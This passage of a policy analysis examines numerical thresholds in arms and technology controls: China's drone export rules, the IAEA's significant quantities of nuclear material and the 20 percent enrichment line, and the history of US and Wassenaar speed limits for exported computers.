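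| Certain powerful motors, their speed controllers, and large or adjustable carbon-fiber propeller blades | Not listed | License |

The revision also added software and technology for flight control (including swarm control), navigation and collision avoidance. It removed a catch-all clause specific to drones, but China's general export control law still covers exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism.

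*China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the ministry attributed the changes to recent technical and industrial developments described by companies. Guo's figures support this explanation better for the spraying limit than for the endurance limit. He writes that crop-spraying drones with a 40-kilogram payload were recently top-end products, while mainstream models now carry 80 kilograms or more. Eighty liters of water weighs 80 kilograms, so the new spraying limit roughly matches an ordinary machine. But China tripled the endurance limit, while the endurance of mainstream commercial drones has risen by only about 10 to 20 percent. Competition is a likelier reason for that change. Guo cites the American relaxations, and China's new three-hour figure matches the one the United States had adopted two months earlier.

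This was China's third revision aimed specifically at drones since 2023. In July of that year it imposed temporary controls on certain drones weighing more than seven kilograms, and in July 2024 it repealed them. The 2026 revision needed approval from China's cabinet and top military body but not the consent of any foreign government, and it took effect thirty days after publication. Beforehand, China informed the governments with which it holds regular export control talks.

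Guo attributes the stricter rules on parts to the growing role of drones in recent wars, where they have destroyed tanks and strategic bombers. Controls on finished aircraft do little to stop a buyer who can import the components and assemble a drone. The new entries for motors, speed controllers and blades contain eight numerical limits, including 48 volts and a blade length of 762 millimeters. China may have to revise these too as civilian parts improve.

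## How much nuclear material counts as significant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used the same significant quantities for plutonium and uranium since 1977. An IAEA spokesman conceded in 1994 that the figures were too high, but the agency has kept them, largely because lower ones would require more money, more inspections and the agreement of the governments that would have to fund or undergo those inspections.

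### The values and what they allow for

The significant quantity (SQ) differs from one material to another. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
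| Thorium | 20 metric tons |

Most reactors and uranium bombs depend on uranium-235, an isotope, or variety, of uranium. It makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched if the share is 20 percent or more, and low-enriched if it is above the natural level but below 20 percent.

The uranium values count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on its enrichment. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as does 125 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. Reaching 75 kilograms of uranium-235 takes 1,500 kilograms of power-reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, or roughly ten metric tons of natural uranium.

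The glossary classifies plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium as "direct use" materials, which a state could use in a weapon without enriching them further or converting them in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium and thorium are "indirect use" materials because they need one of those steps first.

An SQ is larger than a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, because it includes material that a state would unavoidably lose in processing and manufacture. It also assumes a fairly inexperienced bomb maker. In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) acknowledged that the established nuclear powers could build a bomb with less, but it treated their methods as special cases. The officials who chose 500 kilograms for the missile threshold made a similar assumption about the skill of a new nuclear state.

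The booklet also explains that SQs concern governments, not thieves. A system that protects a plant against theft or terrorism may treat a much smaller amount as significant, for example because plutonium is toxic.

### From an undefined phrase to a number

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. By the end of that year, the IAEA's Board of Governors had approved a model for the safeguards agreements that the treaty requires. The model states the technical objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. It does not define "timely" or "significant quantities," so inspectors could not tell from it how often to visit a plant or how much missing material should worry them.

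The IAEA gave that task to SAGSI, its panel of expert advisers, which spent several years on it. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the panel found that four things needed numbers: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977, describing them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The agency accepted them as such and presented them to the Board in its safeguards report for that year.

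The 1983 booklet cites a United Nations report of October 1967 on the effects of nuclear weapons for the amounts of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235 needed for one explosive device. The IAEA set the SQs for direct-use materials at the same weights, so the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium come from an expert estimate that predates the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature nine months after the report.

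The IAEA wrote in its booklet that nobody could deduce the goals from physical or technical axioms, and that "policy as well as technical factors" had to enter into the choice. The provisional values would apply until the agency developed new goals that made safeguards more effective and efficient. The agency printed the values in its first safeguards glossary in 1980, and the 2022 edition still has them.

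### How the number shapes inspections

The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has two parts, and both use the significant quantity (SQ). For the quantity part, inspectors must be able to conclude that less than one SQ has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year. For the timeliness part, they must check often enough during the year to notice if an SQ disappears all at once. Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity part in its overall evaluation.

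The interval between checks depends on the detection time, which the IAEA bases on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. Cochran lists the goals that applied in 2005: one month for direct-use material such as separated plutonium, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel, and one year for indirect-use material. The IAEA could allow longer intervals in a country where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

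Cochran objected that a month was longer than the days or weeks the agency itself estimated a state would need if it had already prepared everything else. The 1983 booklet gives a practical reason for the gap. A complete inventory of a plutonium processing plant can take more than ten days, and the operator has to stop production and clean out the equipment. Most operators would resist doing this more than once or twice a year. Between inventories, inspectors rely on cameras, seals and partial checks. The detection goals, like the SQs, were therefore a compromise between what a state could do and what plant operators would tolerate.

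The SQ also affects how much work inspectors do on each visit. Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical containers, each with one kilogram of plutonium, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of noticing if one SQ is missing. If they open a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the containers and *k* of the 1,000 are empty, their chance of finding at least one empty container is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With an SQ of 8 kilograms, *k* is 8 and they have to open about 250 containers. They have to open about 440 with an SQ of 4 kilograms and 900 with an SQ of 1 kilogram.

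The target at a facility may be stricter or looser than one SQ. The booklet says that inspectors counting fuel at a typical research reactor aim to notice if a single assembly is missing, and an assembly normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium. Large plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check. In the early 1980s, measurement errors were generally about 1 percent of the material measured, which could exceed one SQ at a large enough plant. The IAEA thought it unreasonable to set a target that nobody could meet, so it accepted a looser one at a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium. It admitted that the situation was "obviously not entirely satisfactory."

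### The request for an eightfold cut

In the summer of 1994, German authorities seized several consignments of nuclear material believed to have been smuggled from Russia. Newspapers compared each seizure with the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which they estimated at anywhere from about 6 to 10 kilograms. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, who worked on nuclear weapons issues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, believed all these figures were too high and that the IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) was partly responsible.

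On August 18, Cochran and Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and asked him to cut the significant quantities for direct-use materials by a factor of about eight. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a revised version of the report they published with the letter, proposes 1 kilogram for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kilograms for uranium-235.

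Cochran and Paine argued that the IAEA had misjudged whom it was guarding against. Safeguards apply to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany as well as to beginners, and American weapon designers had known since the early 1950s how to build a weapon with much less material than the significant quantity (SQ) implies. Much of the relevant knowledge had since become public. They also thought that an SQ should be well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a government could combine material from several places. The IAEA had instead raised the figure by adding an allowance for losses.

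Several weapons experts agreed in part. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, told the New York Times that the plutonium figure should fall to 4 kilograms and perhaps somewhat lower. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory thought it probably made sense to reduce the figure if that was economically feasible. Other experts told the newspaper that the original rules had probably been weakened by disinformation meant to convince would-be nuclear states that bombs were hard to build, and by a wish to keep controls loose enough for the nuclear industry to grow.

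Carson Mark, a former leader of weapon design at Los Alamos, strongly disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could, and he told the Wall Street Journal that announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake." His objection is a good reason not to exaggerate what a smuggler could do with a kilogram of plutonium, but it is a weaker defense of the SQ, which concerns governments with laboratories and engineers.

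The industry objected to the cost. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company that separated plutonium from used fuel, said operators would have to refit their plants to measure smaller quantities everywhere. She suspected that the proposal's real aim was to shut down the reprocessing industry. Cochran did want the world to stop using weapons-usable material in commerce, but he argued that as long as companies used it, safeguards should be adequate to protect it.

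David Kyd, the IAEA's spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states set the benchmarks. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. The states preferred the higher figures partly because of the cost of inspections. The agency was spending $68 million a year on them, with 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries, and Kyd thought that lowering the thresholds could easily double that cost.

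Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, gave the formal reply, which Cochran and Paine reprint, on September 13. He confirmed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and each time found insufficient justification for a change, after considering the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. He added that detection is a matter of degree, and that inspectors have some chance of noticing the loss of any amount, including amounts below 8 kilograms.

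Pellaud's last point is correct, and it makes the SQ less dangerous than its critics sometimes imply. But his list of factors is hard to reconcile with the official definition of an SQ, because the cost of inspections has no bearing on how much material a weapon requires. On the technical question, Cochran and Paine had the better case for reducing the SQ, though not necessarily by as much as they requested. The IAEA was defending a judgment about how much certainty its members would pay for, but it presented that judgment as an estimate of how much material a weapon requires.

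### Lower figures in American rules

The United States uses smaller quantities in its domestic rules. Cochran and Paine report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, applied its strictest security and accounting rules to anyone holding at least 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, used the same thresholds for metal and finished components. For less convenient chemical forms, its strictest rules began at 6 kilograms of plutonium or 20 kilograms of uranium-235.

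Comparing the American thresholds with the significant quantity (SQ) can be misleading because they serve different purposes. The American thresholds determine when an operator must add guards, barriers and stricter accounting to protect against theft, at its own or the American government's expense. The SQ is used to set what an international agency should be able to detect in the countries it inspects. A government can reasonably choose a lower number for protecting against theft.

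The Energy Department's equivalent of the SQ is more awkward for the IAEA. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives it as 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the international value, and attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1994 that the department had recently adopted 4 kilograms as its estimate of the plutonium needed for a small nuclear weapon, which is much closer to what the IAEA's definition describes.

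Some critics don't want every SQ lowered. Moore cites a 2016 review in *The Nonproliferation Review* by Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, who compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the current values could leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Their proposed changes could make safeguards more effective and reduce costs, though they acknowledged drawbacks. This approach is more promising than a uniform cut, because savings on some materials could pay for closer attention to others.

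### Why a smaller number costs more

Moore writes that if the IAEA cut the plutonium SQ from 8 kilograms to 4, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could remove an SQ between visits. A plant that adds 2 kilograms of plutonium to its store each month accumulates another 8 kilograms in four months and another 4 kilograms in two. Inspecting at least once in each such period would therefore require six visits a year instead of three.

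The doubling is only a rough guide. Detection times are stated in months and would not automatically change with the SQ, so a plant already inspected monthly might get longer visits and larger samples rather than more visits. Facilities with between 4 and 8 kilograms of plutonium, which now hold less than one SQ, would probably need closer attention for the first time. Costs also would not necessarily keep rising in proportion to each cut. In the 1,000-container example, reducing the SQ to an eighth increases the sample from 250 to 900, less than fourfold, because inspectors cannot open more containers than there are.

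A lower SQ would also burden plant operators. Cochran and Paine describe a small fuel plant that processes about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, of which some 15 kilograms remains in pipes and equipment. The operator can estimate that residue only to within about 10 percent, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. With an SQ of 8 kilograms, the uncertainty approaches a worrying level after about five years. With an SQ of 1 kilogram, it does so within the first year, and the IAEA would have to request a shutdown to clean out and weigh the material. Cochran and Paine saw this as proof that the present SQ was too lax, but an operator would have to stop the plant every year.

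These costs would fall on the governments that have to agree to the change. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded and any revision of the SQs as "a politically charged issue among the member states." The members that contribute most to the budget would have to pay for additional inspectors, and those with large civilian nuclear industries would have to admit inspectors more often. Few governments would see a visible benefit, since their own nuclear material would be no safer and the agency would only be somewhat more likely to catch a neighbor diverting material.

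Lowering the SQ without adding money might accomplish little. Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries already kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. If the IAEA had halved the SQ and kept the same staff, it would have missed its goals by more, but the gap would at least have been public. Moore similarly argues that the agency should recognize any "hole" in the system, evaluate it continually and adjust the values if the risk becomes too great.

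The IAEA has changed its safeguards procedures instead of the SQs. Pellaud told Cochran and Paine in 1994 that the agency was studying the SQs as part of a larger program to strengthen safeguards. The main problem then was that some governments had hidden entire nuclear activities from inspectors. A smaller SQ would have helped little, because it is used to detect material missing from the accounts, and the hidden material had never been entered in them. The program led in 1997 to a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

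Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has also written individual safeguards plans for a growing number of states, based partly on each state's nuclear capabilities and record of cooperation. Where it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce routine checks at some facilities. Two states with the same amount of plutonium may therefore have different inspection schedules, even though the significant quantity is 8 kilograms in both. The agency could make these changes without reopening the argument about how much plutonium a bomb requires.

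### Where the 20 percent line came from

The IAEA uses one value for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent and another for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser trace this line to a 1954 American decision about exports, three years before the IAEA was founded.

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for civilian use. A National Security Council directive of August 1954 recommended that the United States help other countries build research reactors, partly because whoever bought one might later buy an American power plant. The directive specified that the fuel should be "of less than weapons grade," but no official had determined what that meant for uranium.

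Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed in a memorandum that uranium enriched to 10 percent or less be considered safe in any quantity. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would be acceptable if each country's total stayed below a cap, which became smaller as enrichment increased. American research reactors used weapon-grade fuel at the time. Hafstad estimated that they would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 with 20 percent enriched fuel, and he did not expect this to be a large sacrifice in cost or usefulness. The 20 percent line was a compromise between the risk of weapons and the performance of reactors, and the cap was meant to limit the remaining risk.

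The cap did not last. Hafstad had expected most foreign customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold several larger ones, and just one could hold nearly as much fuel as the cap allowed. Countries with several reactors, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded it. In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20 percent limit as well and began to export weapon-grade uranium for research reactors. By 1978 it had shipped almost 18 metric tons of highly enriched uranium abroad.

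Growing concern about proliferation then revived the 20 percent line. In 1978 the United States started a program to convert research reactors to fuel enriched to below 20 percent, but nobody revived the cap. Two years later an IAEA-led international study of the nuclear fuel cycle called enrichment of 20 percent or less a "fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability." The IAEA's glossary of the same year put all uranium enriched to below 20 percent in the indirect-use class. Hafstad's judgment about the range from 10 to 20 percent, originally conditional, was now treated as unconditional.

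There are still good reasons to prefer fuel enriched to just under 20 percent for research reactors. The remaining uranium-238 partly turns into plutonium while a reactor runs, so reducing enrichment further can create a different proliferation problem. In *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, Glaser (2005) therefore reviewed why designers chose this level by evaluating the strategic value of all the nuclear material involved in running a reactor. His analysis supports the limit as a design target for small research reactors, but it does not establish that such fuel is harmless regardless of quantity.

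### Fuel just below the line

The missing cap matters more now because companies want to use this fuel in power reactors. Today's light-water power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Many proposed small modular reactors would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to just under 20 percent in some designs. The United States is trying to build up a supply, and in May 2026 it announced a delivery of HALEU from a Japanese research facility. *USA and Japan mark historic HALEU shipment*, a World Nuclear News report, describes the delivery as the largest single international uranium shipment in the history of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) also celebrates the transfer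 as a nonproliferation success, which suggests that the agency does not consider the material entirely harmless.

In a June 2024 article in *Science*, the scientists Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel challenged the 20 percent enrichment line. They found that a state or group could use HALEU in a weapon without enriching it further, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). The organization, where Lyman works, warned against letting HALEU become a standard reactor fuel before American agencies had reviewed its security and decided on restrictions.

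The American Nuclear Society disputed the article in an open letter to the journal that September, though it agreed that experts should keep evaluating the proliferation risks of nuclear materials. The scientists replied in November. According to the NNSA, both sides recommended that it evaluate the risk that reactors using HALEU could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 2025 its administrator, Jill Hruby, announced that the agency was finalizing plans for a study by the National Academies. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) quotes her as saying that the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel are all important factors. The present line depends only on enrichment.

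Lyman returned to the subject in November 2025, after the release of a nearly fifty-year-old document in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission commented on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile content. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), which published his article, summarized him as concluding that small modular reactors using fuel enriched from 10 to just under 20 percent urgently need an international review. Moore wrote his explanation of the SQ in response. He called the article excellent but objected to its description of an SQ as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type bomb.

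The line has large effects on safeguards. At 20 percent enrichment, an SQ is 125 kilograms of uranium, and inspectors usually aim to detect its loss from fresh fuel within a month. At 19.75 percent, the material is nearly the same, but an SQ is about 380 kilograms and the goal is a year. Cochran pointed out in 2005 that a state could further enrich an SQ of uranium from just below the line into about three SQs of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also applies the 75-kilogram value to fuel at both 19.75 percent and 5 percent, although the first has already undergone much more of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

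The IAEA's model safeguards agreement uses another metric, the effective kilogram, which changes more gradually with enrichment. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A metric ton of uranium counts as 2.5 effective kilograms at 5 percent, 39 at 19.75 percent and 40 at 20 percent. An SQ based on a similar formula would treat HALEU very differently from ordinary reactor fuel, with no sudden jump at 20 percent. The agency could also keep the 20 percent line and add a smaller SQ for uranium between 10 and 20 percent, the range for which Hafstad wanted a cap. Either change would mean more inspections for the new reactors and would be easier to introduce before many countries have bought them.

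## Speed limits for exported computers

Governments have revised their speed limits for exported computers far more often than the missile threshold or the IAEA's significant quantities, because computers kept getting faster. From 1993 to January 2002 the United States raised its limit seven times, nearly a thousandfold in all, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the metric used to set the limits.

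### From named machines to MTOPS

Through the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly every computer to communist countries. Personal computers made this impractical because manufacturers around the world were producing millions of them, and no government could track them all. In January 1985 the Commerce Department therefore released the first of these machines from control, including IBM's PC-XT. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study published by Stanford University's arms control center, recounts this history. After that first release, officials had to separate mass-market machines from the supercomputers they still hoped to control.

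Japanese firms began to compete with American supercomputer makers in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. At first they used a list of the ten or so fastest machines. American officials added any new computer that could perform more than 100 million floating-point operations a second. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to regard licensing decisions as arbitrary.

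Congress then required a published definition. The Commerce Department's first proposal, in December 1988, was 160 million operations a second, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer. In June 1990 COCOM adopted a broader measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP included operations other than floating-point arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine handled, and could be used to rate slow computers as well as fast ones.

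The United States and Japan set their supercomputer limit at 195 MTOPS in 1991. The Clinton administration proposed 2,000 in September 1993 but agreed with Japan on 1,500 that December. By then officials were classing makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines used by engineers and designers, as supercomputer makers. When Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee had asked him to raise the limits because the company was building workstations that exceeded them.

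### The Stanford test

The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the Stanford study, which Goodman and colleagues completed in about three months. They argued that a speed limit makes sense only if some important military problem requires a fast computer, some country of concern can use one for that purpose, and governments and manufacturers can control where such computers go.

These conditions give a range for the limit. Let *L* be the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern can already obtain, either because they build it themselves or because exporters can no longer control it. Let *U* be the lowest speed above *L* that an important military use requires. A workable limit *T* satisfies *L* < *T* < *U*. If officials set the limit below *L*, they burden exporters without denying anyone a computer. If they set it above *U*, they release machines they could have withheld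 from a military program. If no important use requires more than *L*, no workable limit exists.

To estimate *L*, the researchers asked what makes a computer hard to control. Small machines are easy to move, and old ones pass to new owners without the manufacturer's knowledge. A company that sells through dealers may never learn who the final buyer is. Manufacturers thought they would lose track of a model once between 200 and several thousand units were in use. Silicon Graphics' Challenge series had passed that point. Dealers sold it widely, and a buyer could start with a small version below the limit and add processors later without the company's help.

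The researchers assumed that such a model escaped control about two years after its first sale. They therefore put *L* at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. The limit then in force was 1,500 MTOPS, well below *L*.

To estimate *U*, the researchers asked people working on military programs to name the smallest computer that would do each job usefully. The answer often depended on how soon the results were needed, since a forecast that arrives after the battle has no value. They compared the answers with the requirements of about 600 research, design and testing applications, most of which needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Restricting the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon had been one of the main reasons for the limits during the Cold War, but exporters could no longer control it. The remaining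 uses were mostly conventional. One group, which included the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

A limit of 7,000 MTOPS would have given up very little more than a limit of 4,000, and it would have remained workable through 1996. The researchers advised the government to repeat the review at least once a year. Officials had tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up, which left outdated limits in place.

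*Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for changes that Clinton announced in October 1995, according to a Georgia Tech description of the study. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the government for relying on the study. GAO found that it lacked evidence for its conclusion that computers were uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed how countries of concern could use them for military purposes.

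The second criticism is more serious. The researchers could estimate the lower bound, *L*, from sales and product plans, but their estimate of the upper bound, *U*, relied on American practice. They acknowledged that scientists with poor equipment might write more efficient programs and need less computing power. Goodman and Wolcott tried again with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They asked the American national security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which purposes, but received few answers. Without that information, officials could update *L* much more easily than *U*.

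### Seven thousand to 190,000 in six years

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 consisted mainly of close allies, which could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 countries, including many in Asia, Africa and Latin America, could buy fairly fast ones. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries that raised military or proliferation concerns, among them China, India, Israel and Russia. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing.

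The dispute was mainly about Tier 3. The table gives the speed of the fastest computer that a company could export there without a license, followed by the limits on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list. Even for computers below the Tier 3 limit, a company needed a license if the buyer worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles.

| Date | Limit | Value | Conditions or later steps |
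|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | US, Tier 3 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers only; 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 1999 | US, Tier 3 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers only; military limit rose to 6,500 in January 2000 |
| By mid-2000 | US, Tier 3 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers only |
| August 2000 | US, Tier 3 | 28,000 MTOPS | Same limit for civilian and military buyers |
| January 2001 (announced) | US, Tier 3 | 85,000 MTOPS | No advance notice below the limit from March 2001 |
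| March 2002 | US, Tier 3 | 190,000 MTOPS | No advance notice below the limit; reports after shipment for licensed sales above it |
| December 2002 | Wassenaar list | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 28,000 | United States adopted it in December 2003 |
| December 2005 | Wassenaar list | 0.75 WT (new metric) | United States adopted it in April 2006 |
| December 2009 | Wassenaar list | 1.5 WT | President reported it to Congress in February 2011 |
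| By 2023 | Wassenaar list | 70 WT | |

The unit WT stands for weighted teraflops, the unit of the metric that replaced MTOPS.

The first limit of 7,000 MTOPS was within the range the Stanford study had recommended, but it remained in force for more than three years despite the advice to review it annually. Officials then raised it five times in less than three years. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) attributed the first of these increases to the "rapid evolution of computer technology." The bureau, then the Commerce Department's export control agency, judged that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control.

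In March 2002 the United States raised its Tier 3 limit to 190,000 MTOPS, while the Wassenaar list still had 28,000. It used a license exception in its own rules, so it did not need the other members' consent. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder, but the other members agreed to the same figure nine months later. Fast computers were becoming ordinary products for every member's industry, which may explain why the members agreed to this change but never to the American proposal on drones.

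The United States took another year to bring its control list into line. Companies could then export computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license to any destination not under embargo or sanctions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2003). They no longer needed the license exception for Tier 3 for computers up to that speed.

### The reporting law and the missing assessments

Congress had become uneasy about the 1996 relaxation. In November 1997 it passed a defense law for fiscal year 1998 that required companies to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the company had to apply for a license. Companies also had to report on computers after shipping them.

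The President could raise the 2,000 figure only after sending Congress a report and waiting, at first for 180 days. The report had to cover the foreign availability of computers between the old and new levels, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American national security. The first subject corresponds roughly to the lower bound of the Stanford test, and the other two to the upper bound.

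Officials wanted to change the licensing and notice thresholds together, but the wait delayed the change to the notice threshold. In August 1999 a company could ship a 12,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 without a license, but until January 2000 it had to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS. The increases announced in August 2000 likewise did not take full effect until the following fiscal year, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in the Commerce Department's annual report on foreign policy controls. Officials were basing new limits on the processors they expected within six months, so the forecast period had passed by the end of a 180-day wait. By 2002 the wait was 60 days.

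GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) shows how officials arrived at the limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Industry had told them that a new 6,100-MTOPS processor would be available by the fall of 2000, that a computer with four of them would perform at about 24,000 MTOPS, and that an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 would be widely available in early 2001. Officials set the limit slightly above the eight-processor computer's rating. They based it on a forecast of *L* plus a small margin and did not use an estimate of *U*.

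The President's report also covered few military uses. It discussed 22 applications, whereas the 1998 study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines rated between 20,000 and 28,000. The count of 172 somewhat overstates what was left out because, according to the study, a program that runs on a fast machine may not need one. But the law required the administration to address the military uses, and the Defense Department told GAO that it lacked the resources for an independent review.

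GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made the same criticism of the increase announced in January 2001. A year later, the administration justified a limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the administration had named and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to do so, because there was little software or demand for a machine that powerful. Commerce officials had not checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability, and they told GAO they lacked the resources for one.

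GAO also learned that computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. This makes the decision harder to justify under the Stanford test. The survey of manufacturers suggests that, in early 2002, countries of concern mostly could not obtain complete machines this fast. If so, the new limit gave up nearly everything that a lower one might have protected. If they could already obtain such machines, hardly any military use was left for a limit to protect.

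The State Department admitted gaps in the President's report but replied that governments could no longer control fast computing, because a buyer could link many slower computers. That was a better argument for relaxing the limit than the Itanium forecast, but the President's report had not based the new figure on it.

### Two complaints about the same number

Computer companies complained mainly that the limits lagged behind their products. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe the companies' argument that restrictions would only send buyers to foreign competitors. Ordinary desktop computers on sale in 2004 performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, a range mostly above the limit that had applied to civilian buyers in Tier 3 until August 1999. If officials had kept that limit, civilian buyers such as Chinese schools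 would soon have needed an American license to buy a desktop.

The companies had a weaker case in 2001, when a coalition of them asked for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. That year the Commerce Department received only 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none in that class to China, Russia or India. Applying for a license still took time and effort, but few sales depended on the outcome, and there was little sign that a foreign rival was ready to take them.

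Critics in Congress objected that each increase came without a clear account of its effect on national security. A 2001 Energy Department report gave them some support, concluding that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapon designers looking for gaps in their nuclear program. The U.S. government also had trouble checking how buyers used the computers it licensed. More than 700 checks in China were outstanding in early 2002, and the Chinese government decided when American officials could carry them out.

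Supporters of the industry tried to repeal the 1998 law's computer provisions in May 2003, but the House of Representatives rejected the repeal by 217 to 207.

The law required the administration to explain the increases publicly, which let GAO check the explanations against the facts. GAO found fault with the President's justifications in 2000, 2001 and 2002, but each higher limit still took effect because Congress had required an assessment without making the increase depend on its quality.

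### Why MTOPS failed

A cluster is a group of separate computers that share the work on a problem. By 1999 researchers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the American limit of August 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned in February 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

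The CTP formula could rate a machine with many processors. It counted the first in full and gave less weight to the rest, since processors lose time exchanging data. For processors that did not share memory but had fast connections, the second through the thirty-second counted at 75 percent, the next 32 at 60 percent, the next 192 at 45 percent and any others at 30 percent. Suppose a manufacturer joined 100 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each in one machine. Its rating would be

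1,000 + 31 × 750 + 32 × 600 + 36 × 450 = 59,650 MTOPS.

In late 2000 a company would have needed a license to sell that machine to China. It could have sold 100 separate computers of 1,000 MTOPS without a license, and the buyer could have connected them. Because the limit applied to each machine as sold, preventing this would have required a limit low enough to cover every desktop computer.

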